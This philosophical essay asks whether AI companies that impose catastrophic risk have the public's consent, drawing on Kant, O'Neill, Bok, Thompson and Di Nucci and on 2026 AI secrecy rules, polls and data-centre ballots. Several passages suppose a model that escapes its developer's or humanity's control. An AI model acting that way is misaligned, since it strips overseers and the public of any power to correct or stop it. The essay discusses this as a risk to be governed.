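Kant offered a test for secret policies in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim is incompatible with publicity, meaning that announcing the maxim would defeat its purpose or provoke everyone to resist. In one of his examples, a state intends to attack a neighbour just because the neighbour is growing powerful. If the state announced this policy, the neighbour would strike first. The policy can succeed only in secret, so Kant concludes that it is unjust.

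This resembles O'Neill's account of deceit, since a false promise also fails once the lender knows it is false. But a secret policy can pass Kant's test if its makers could announce it. For example, Anthropic's practice of testing a model on random websites might well have survived an announcement, yet it failed O'Neill's knowledge condition because the websites' owners had no way to find out about it.

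The two tests can also give different results when the person acting is very powerful. Kant warns that a maxim compatible with publicity is not necessarily just, since somebody with overwhelming power has no need to hide his plans. A ruler who is sure of his army can announce that he will execute every rebel. Many such open threats fail O'Neill's refusal condition, as the moneylender's does. An AI company that spoke frankly about a dangerous project because nobody could stop it would likewise pass the simple version of Kant's test and fail O'Neill's.

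Kant's second, less often quoted principle is that a maxim that *needs* publicity to succeed agrees with both justice and politics. The campaign to replace weak encryption is a good example, because it can't work unless millions of people hear about it and act.

Kant's publicity principle allows some secrets, although he forbade lying even to the murderer at the door. The companies could not publish their attack without defeating the purpose of secrecy, but they did announce that they were withholding it. The principle applies to their maxim, which was to withhold the attack until people have had time to replace the encryption. The people at risk can hear that maxim without having any reason to resist it.

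### Agreeing to a policy of secrecy

Two later writers used this distinction to explain when a democracy may keep secrets. In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok argued that a government may use deceptive practices only if people can openly debate them and consent to them in advance. Her examples include unmarked police cars, which would be pointless if drivers could identify them. Drivers and other citizens can still know that the police use such cars and ask their representatives to ban them.

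The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), applied the idea to secrecy in general. Some policies that citizens want would fail if officials carried them out in full view, so a democracy that banned all secrets could not carry out some of its own decisions. Thompson argues that officials may keep a particular secret only if the decision to allow that kind of secrecy was itself public. He also recommends keeping secrets only partly or for a limited time when that is enough.

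Unlike Kant, Bok and Thompson want an actual debate, not just officials' judgment that the public would accept a policy if it heard about it. O'Neill rejects that kind of hypothetical consent, so their answer fits her test fairly well. Someone can consent to a policy of withholding certain facts without knowing the facts, as Korsgaard's example of the patient and her doctor shows. But the policy must be specific enough to refuse. Almost any government could announce that it keeps secrets "when national security requires it", so people would learn very little from the announcement. They need to know what sort of facts officials may withhold, for how long, and who checks that officials have kept to the policy.

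The US government has published a policy of this kind for ordinary software flaws. The charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, released in 2017, sets out how agencies decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. Critics can read the charter and object, for example, that the NSA runs the secretariat. By contrast, the public learned of the NSA's proposed rules for AI code-breaking research from anonymous sources. The Jerusalem Post reports that the rules might require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first. The NSA has shown the proposals to AI companies, and it could publish them without revealing weaknesses in RSA or any other encryption method.

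OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. He may be right, because a company should not decide alone how long everyone's messages stay exposed. But under Bok's and Thompson's accounts, the government would have to make the rules for those decisions in public.

### Public rules and the power to stop a model

California, New York and the EU have published rules on what companies may keep from the public. The US federal government has published no such rules for its review of models, though it has shown that it can stop a model.

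| | Are the secrecy rules public? | Who sees more than the public? | Can the government stop a risky model under the arrangement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Office of Emergency Services | No, but it can seek fines for breaking the law |
| New York | Yes | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No, but it can seek fines for breaking the law |
| European Union | Yes | AI Office | Yes, the Commission can require its withdrawal from the EU market |
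| US federal framework | Mostly not | NSA and other agencies | In practice, yes |

SB 53 does well on the public part of Thompson's account. Legislators debated it openly, it lists the grounds for removing passages, and Californians who dislike it can vote for somebody who will change it. They can also notice that the rule on trade secrets is too generous, because companies have to describe what they removed. The confidential summaries about internal use are harder to defend. Some details could help a thief or a terrorist, which is a reason to remove those details, as companies already do from their published reports, but not to withhold the conclusion. If a summary said that a company's internal model might escape the company's control, the public would not learn of it, and the office that received the summary would have no power under SB 53 to make the company stop. The California Legislature's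 *California SB 53* (2025) states that legislators want more transparency but that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care".

New York came closer to giving the state the power to refuse. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version omitted the ban.

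The EU's arrangement satisfies more of O'Neill's test than the others. Its rules are public, its officials see the full reports, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to act on them. The Commission resembles the union negotiator, but it is more distant from the people it represents because Europeans do not directly elect the commissioners. The main gap is that the full report is not due until a model goes on the market, and the developer may have been using the model internally for months by then.

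The federal review has the opposite weakness to SB 53. Officials can refuse on the public's behalf, and have done so, but people cannot judge whether they are refusing the right things. Officials might approve a model that the public would have rejected. Secrecy about a particular model's flaws could be justified in the same way as secrecy about the encryption attack. Refusing to explain the review's framework is much harder to justify, because knowing the rules does not show anyone how to build a weapon.

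Thompson's preference for temporary secrecy makes sense partly because citizens who later learn what officials hid can punish them or change the rules. After a catastrophe there may be nobody left to do either, so the size and general nature of a catastrophic risk would have to be public from the start, even if some technical details stayed secret.

### People governed by other states

Bok and Thompson were writing about citizens of a democracy, who can challenge its policy on secrets. Most people whom a frontier model could harm are not citizens of the country where its developer is based. An Indian farmer cannot vote in California, and neither its Office of Emergency Services nor the European AI Office is accountable to her. If an American company tells the American government about a danger to everyone, that government represents only about 4% of the people at risk.

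Governments sometimes share risk information with each other. Martin reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency learned about the encryption weaknesses from its American partner through classified channels. The British agency's chief technology officer said that questions about why the details were not public were "for NSA". So British officials knew about the danger before the British public did, but another country's agency decided what they could say. Countries outside such partnerships had to wait for the announcement on 2 December. The NSA tries to read some of these countries' communications, and their citizens have little reason to accept it as their representative.

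Those governments could negotiate for access to the confidential reports, but this would take years and would still leave out people whose governments tell them nothing. A public warning reaches these people more easily. Once the NSA had published its advice, a hospital in Nairobi could start replacing its encryption without asking the US government. A warning about a model that might escape human control would reach the hospital just as quickly, but its technicians would have nothing to replace in response.

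## A public that knows of the risk but cannot refuse it

Suppose every AI company published its risk estimates, its incidents and the abilities of its unreleased models, in words anyone could follow. People would then know what the companies were planning, and the knowledge condition would hold. But nobody could opt out of the risk. If a model escaped human control and caused a catastrophe, people who had objected to building it would be in as much danger as everyone else.

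Some company leaders already warn of catastrophe in public and keep building AI. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, a column by Steven Boykey Sidley, quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who says that the leaders of the top AI companies see a 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity. "Did they ask us?" Harris says, and he wonders whether eight billion people know what the leaders believe. He doesn't name the leaders, and some of the figures they have given in public, such as Dario Amodei's 25%, are for something vaguer than extinction. Full disclosure would deal with only half of Harris's complaint, because people would know what the leaders believe but still wouldn't have been asked.

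### Is it coercion?

O'Neill writes that coercion may be "brutally plain", and her moneylender hides nothing from his debtor. An AI company that describes a danger honestly and then goes ahead resembles him, because describing the danger does not give anyone a choice.

Unlike the moneylender, who threatens the debtor to get his land, the AI company makes no threat. In *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick treats threatening someone to change what she does as the usual form of coercion. An AI company wants nothing from most of the people it endangers, and would build the same model if they didn't exist. When it says that somebody less careful will build the technology if it doesn't, it is giving a warning rather than making a threat, because it doesn't control its rivals.

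A factory that pollutes a river is a closer comparison. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, O'Neill (2001) mentions pollution as an example of "unconsented-to risks", which she calls a constant theme of environmental ethics. The owner does not threaten the villagers downstream, but they cannot refuse the poison in their water. The refusal condition applies to the owner as well as the moneylender, because it depends only on whether a refusal would change the plan.

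The villagers are worse off than the debtor in one respect. He can still choose to keep his land and lose the loan, terrible as that is. If the villagers cannot move away, they have no choice, and the public has none with a superintelligence, because nobody can move away from it.

### Refusing to use AI

People can refuse to use AI products, which protects them from some harms. Someone who never asks a chatbot about his symptoms cannot get bad medical advice from one, but he could still fall ill in an epidemic that somebody started with a chatbot's help. A large boycott could slow development by cutting the companies' income, but one person's refusal makes no noticeable difference.

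Surveys make it hard to believe that people who use a company's AI products have consented to what it is doing, as the company might argue. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that more Americans are using chatbots, while opinions of AI and the speed of its development lean negative. According to AInauten, a news site that summarised the report, 49% of the 5,119 adults surveyed use chatbots at least occasionally, up from 33% in 2024, and 63% think AI is advancing too quickly. These groups add up to 112%, so at least 12% of adults must both use chatbots and think AI is advancing too quickly, and the true overlap is probably much larger. Among adults under 30, who use chatbots the most, 48% expect AI to have negative effects on society.

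People consent to a plan under a particular description, like the patient who gave blood for a cholesterol test. A student who pays an AI company for help with her essays has agreed to its terms of service. She may know that the company will spend some of her money on building a superintelligence, and perhaps this gives her a small share of the responsibility, but she has not agreed to be put at risk by it. She certainly hasn't agreed for her grandfather, who has never used a chatbot and is in the same danger. Even if using AI counted as consent, about half of American adults would not have given it.

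### Voting against data centres

Americans have had more success refusing the data centres that AI runs in. On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026). The measures they approved included five full bans, in California, Florida and Ohio, and twelve partial bans. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to review certain developments, including data centres.

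These votes largely satisfy the refusal condition for the objections that voters had. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports concern about electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports anger over utility bills and pollution. A town that bans data centres keeps its land for other uses and avoids the local pollution. But the company can build in the next county or another country, and a dangerous model trained there threatens the town just as much.

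If hundreds of towns did the same, computing power would become scarcer and AI development might slow down everywhere. But that would be a side effect, and it would be a mistake to conclude from the November votes that voters either accepted or rejected the catastrophic risk.

With nuclear power, too, people could act on some objections but not others. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 because it accepted that the state's reasons were economic. Federal law did not let a state ban a plant because it feared radiation, so Californians could refuse a reactor for its expense but had to leave its safety to the federal government. No such law restricts the data-centre votes, but in practice a local ban has much the same limits.

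### Polls and elections

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) lists the answers as "too fast", "about right" (27%) and "too slow" (8%). About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

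Other polls had similar results, though their numbers are not strictly comparable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 63% held this view in February 2026 and 16% were not sure. Among those with an opinion, the share was 75%. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, describes a survey whose question included the usual argument against slowing down. Registered voters could choose careful development, to manage the risks, or rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development.

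These questions were about speed, and people may think AI is moving too fast because they fear for their jobs or dislike its effect on schools. None of the questions covered what chance of catastrophe people would accept, or whether anyone should build a superintelligence at all. The polls therefore show that most Americans dislike the pace of the companies' plan, but not that most would refuse the plan itself.

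Unlike a poll, an election can directly change who makes the law. A federal law could bind every American AI company at once, which no boycott or local ban can do. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bonatesta reports that they will also control most state legislative chambers for the first time since 2010. But President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. If he vetoed a law, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

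Elections also make it hard for people to refuse one particular risk, because a voter picks a single candidate for taxes, abortion, foreign policy and AI together. She may find that neither candidate opposes superintelligence. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. The government has the power to refuse, as it showed when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, but the public can use that power only through officials, who may have other priorities.

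### Does silence count as consent?

Most people have never written to a legislator or joined a protest about AI, and someone might conclude that they accept it. The philosopher Di Nucci defends a version of this view in *Consent ain't anything*. He argues that people consent if they have access to dissent and do not dissent, even if they feel no approval and perform no act of agreement.

In an example Di Nucci takes from the philosopher A. John Simmons, a company chairman tells the board that he is moving next week's meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so everyone has agreed to the change, including any member who has no opinion. But Di Nucci counts silence as consent only if people have the relevant information, time to think about it and a working way to object. He imagines two Austrian women, Anna and Lena, who read one evening that their country will now treat everyone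 as an organ donor unless they opt out. Both die in a car crash the next morning. Anna had decided she was happy to donate, but on his view neither woman consented, because one night was not long enough. He adds that violence, fear and poverty can also prevent people from objecting.

An AI company could not easily meet these conditions. The public lacks much of the information, and the companies release new models faster than most people can form a view of the old ones. Above all, people cannot exempt themselves from an AI catastrophe by objecting, as they can exempt themselves from organ donation in Austria by sending in the opt-out form. If Lena had lived long enough to send in the form, the hospital would have left her organs alone.

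The company could reply that people are free to vote, protest and write to newspapers. Di Nucci lends this reply some support, suggesting that access to dissent may require less for a country's laws than for serious medical treatment. AI development affects everybody at once, as a law does, but it could kill them, so the medical standard seems more appropriate. Protest also falls short of that standard because officials can ignore it, whereas a hospital has to obey a patient's refusal form.

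David Hume mocked a similar argument in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). John Locke had written that a person tacitly consents to a country's government merely by travelling on its roads. Hume compared this to telling a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep that he consents to the captain's authority by staying, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. A person who objects to the risks of AI has even less choice, because there is nowhere to go to escape them.

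O'Neill is more suspicious of silence than Di Nucci is. In her 2001 article she warns that appealing to tacit consent may suggest that people agree to everything they do not oppose. They may say nothing because they have not noticed what is happening, because they are idle or cynical, or because they know that objecting has bad consequences. But her own test lets a plan go ahead if people had a real opportunity to refuse and stayed silent, so the disagreement matters less than it seems. She and Di Nucci would both ask whether speaking up could have changed the plan.

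The public has not been entirely silent, since 64% of Americans have told a pollster that AI is moving too fast. But Di Nucci points out that citizens' approval of a party does not put it in power unless they vote for it. By the same reasoning, these poll answers are not yet a refusal, because the public would need a channel through which to refuse.

### Asking the public first

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement is only a petition, so companies can ignore it. Development now continues if the public does nothing, but the proposed ban would halt it until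 people agreed to let it resume.

Organ donation shows how much the default can matter. In figures that Di Nucci cites, 27.5% of people counted as donors in the Netherlands, where they then had to sign up, and 85.9% in Sweden, where they had to opt out. Dutch and Swedish opinions on donation probably did not differ that much. Most people keep the default, so whoever sets it largely determines the result, and a company that treats silence as consent has set it in its own favor.

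The statement includes no method for measuring public buy-in. Some of its supporters might accept a favourable poll, but a poll measures approval without giving people the power to refuse. Sidley wants a vote, but admits in Daily Maverick that he has "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper".

In 1978, Austria held a referendum on whether to switch on its first nuclear power station, which had already been built at Zwentendorf. Just over 50% voted no, and the plant never opened. The referendum worked because it asked about one definite step that nobody had yet taken, and because the government obeyed the result. A ballot on AI could also ask about a definite step, such as whether companies may let AI systems develop their own successors, but voters would first need to see the companies' risk estimates.

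The United States has no national referendums, but California voters can pass laws directly, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters there. A law they passed could therefore apply to three of the leading companies, though the companies might move their research elsewhere. Austria's vote had a similar limit. Eight years after Austrians voted against their own reactor, fallout reached them from Chernobyl, a plant they had no say over.

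Other proposals would give the public a continuing part in writing the rules. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that AI systems already govern people by deciding what they see and which of their applications succeed, and that a system working well does not give its owner the right to govern. He points to social media companies, which wrote detailed rules and set up appeals. Meta also created a court-like Oversight Board. These procedures could make particular decisions fairer, but they could not justify Meta having so much power over public speech. AI companies that write "constitutions" for their models face the same difficulty.

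Abiri wants institutions that people already recognise, such as legislatures, to make the important rules and explain them in terms people can follow. He also wants people to be able to challenge decisions and have them corrected. A right of challenge helps somebody whose loan application an AI system has wrongly rejected, but it is little help against a catastrophe, because a challenge comes after the decision. Moving the rules into a legislature would do more, since legislators could decide whether a company may build a system at all. However, Abiri defines legitimacy by whether people believe that power is rightful. They might believe this of a company they could not stop, and that company would still fail O'Neill's test.

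### Could one person veto everything?

If everyone at risk must be able to refuse, it seems that one person could stop any project with wide effects. For example, a single villager could block a flood barrier that would save the rest of the village. No society could function this way, so a test with this requirement would be useless.

O'Neill does not demand that each person consent to a policy that covers everyone. In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), she writes that consent procedures are "useless for selecting public health policies", because such policies have to be uniform for a whole population. A city cannot supply each household with water of the purity it prefers, or quarantine only the people who agree to it. Vaccination is a mixed case. British parents could refuse the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, and for a while their children ran little risk because other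 children had been vaccinated. As more parents refused, they undermined the policy by weakening that protection, including for babies too young for the vaccine.

The risk of a superintelligence is the same for everybody, so individual consent cannot settle whether to run it, but this does not mean that an AI company need not ask anyone. O'Neill explains why a uniform policy cannot wait for every person's agreement. She does not say that whoever is able to impose a uniform risk may do so. Water customers cannot each choose their own level of lead, so a public authority, not the water company, sets the limit, and people who think it too lax can campaign to change it. AI companies are choosing a level of risk for everyone without any such authority.

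So people can only refuse collectively, through a vote or a body that answers to them. As with traffic, this gives each person less power than O'Neill described in 1985. Still, someone who votes against superintelligence and loses has had more say than she has now, because she took part in a decision that could have gone her way.

The value of that share depends partly on whether people can change their minds. O'Neill argues that patients who can always get more information, and can withdraw their consent, have "in effect a veto over what is done". She admits that withdrawal is not always possible. A patient can stop chemotherapy halfway through, but cannot undo the removal of her appendix. Most decisions about AI can be reversed, because a government that regrets allowing a product can take it off the market. Building a superintelligence that nobody can control would be irreversible, so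 one vote would bind people for good, including those who later regretted it.

This is a reason to ask for more than a bare majority before an irreversible step. Many countries already do so before changing their constitutions, and Austria's 50.5% would look like a weak mandate for risking everyone's life. O'Neill does not discuss such thresholds, but she says we may judge "unnecessarily risky treatment" unacceptable even with informed consent, so even a large majority would not make every risk acceptable.

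### If one company stops, others continue

AI companies often say that if one of them stopped, its rivals would carry on, and the public would face the same danger from people who might be less careful. On this view, giving the public a veto over any single company would achieve nothing.

O'Neill's test applies to each agent's maxim separately, so a company cannot pass it by pointing to what other companies do. In her essay on famine, O'Neill says that people must not cheat on their rations, hoard food meant for everyone or profit from others' desperation, even though such wrongs are common in hard times. She accepts that avoiding coercion and deceit in a severe famine "may risk one's own life and require the greatest courage". If a merchant hoards grain and sells it at ten times the price, his buyers have a complaint against him even if he is right that his neighbour would have hoarded it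 instead.

Bernard Williams gave an example of the same problem in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and make faster progress. Judged only by results, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored the difference between what George does and what someone else does after he refuses. A safety-minded AI company reasons similarly when it develops AI because it expects to do so more carefully than the company that would otherwise take its place.

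The company may be right that the world would be no safer if it stopped, and might even be more dangerous. Anyone who judges actions by their consequences will think it absurd to stop in that case, and O'Neill's test cannot show that stopping would be for the best. The test shows only that the existence of rivals, which may be a reason to build a superintelligence, is not evidence that anybody has agreed to the risk or could refuse it.

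The argument also becomes circular when everyone uses it, because each party's excuse is that the others are carrying on. One company continues because a second does, and the second continues because the first does. The President resists a slowdown because of China, and China's leaders can say the same about the United States. Nobody adopted the race as a plan, so the public has no one to whom it could address a refusal of the race as a whole.

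O'Neill's test can still distinguish between competitors by whether they would accept a limit that bound all of them. A company that builds only because its rivals do, and campaigns for an enforceable limit, acts on a different principle from one that makes the same excuse but lobbies against every limit. The second company would have gone ahead anyway, like the dictator who laughs at her victim's consent. Ortutay and Sanders note that even leaders of frontier AI companies are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. That counts in their favour, but the proposals by Amodei and others to pace development would slow the plan without letting the public reject it.

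In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant describes a condition without common laws, in which everyone has to rely on his own strength. He says that people who fight in this condition do each other no wrong, since none of them has any security against the rest, but that they do wrong "in the highest degree" by wanting to remain in it. He thinks they have a duty to set up an authority over all of them. AI companies in a race may likewise have no complaint against one another. But the public is not competing, so it can complain about the danger and about any company or government that resists creating an authority that could end the race.

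Competitors have sometimes accepted such an authority. In the 1980s any maker of CFCs, chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, could say that a rival would supply its customers if it stopped. Governments agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the world has since ended nearly all production. Limiting AI would be harder, because the chemical companies could sell substitutes, but there is no obvious substitute for a superintelligence.

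### People who want the benefits

A woman with an incurable disease may want AI research to go as fast as possible. If a majority votes to stop it, she may die of a disease that a superintelligence could have cured. That decision closely affects her and she cannot refuse it either, so the refusal condition may seem to favour people who say no to the research.

O'Neill separates justice, which forbids using people as mere means, from beneficence, which asks us to help some people with some of their aims. We cannot help everyone with everything, so a company that decides not to develop a drug does not usually wrong the patients who would have taken it, but it does wrong people if it endangers them without giving them a say. She adds that, for Kant, we may nobly risk our own lives for others, but nobody may use our lives for a scheme they coerced or deceived us into joining. A patient may volunteer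 for a dangerous drug trial, for example, but she may not enrol her neighbours without their consent.

This argument answers a company that appeals to the patient to justify its own project. It is less convincing as a defence of a legal ban, because the government would be using force to keep her from a treatment that somebody was willing to develop. A ban therefore needs public agreement as well, and she should have the same vote as the people who fear the technology. In the AP-NORC poll, about half of adults said that promoting innovation was a highly important aim for the government, and eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control, so many people evidently want both.

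They may be able to have much of both. Voters could refuse superintelligence and keep existing AI systems, along with specialised ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and has helped biologists worldwide. The conflict remains for patients whom only a superintelligence could save in time. Nobody knows how many such patients there are, or whether it would save them.

### People without a vote

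Even a fair American vote would leave out most of the people at risk. Foreigners could take part only through their own governments, and only if those governments had some power over the decision, as they would under a treaty. Children cannot vote on such matters in any country, though they would live longest with the result. Many parents would vote with their children in mind.

Future people have no representative who knows what they want. If humanity died out, they would never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether that could wrong them. O'Neill's test is of little use here, because it needs somebody who could have refused. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner who speaks for future generations. The commissioner can advise public bodies and criticise their plans but not block them.
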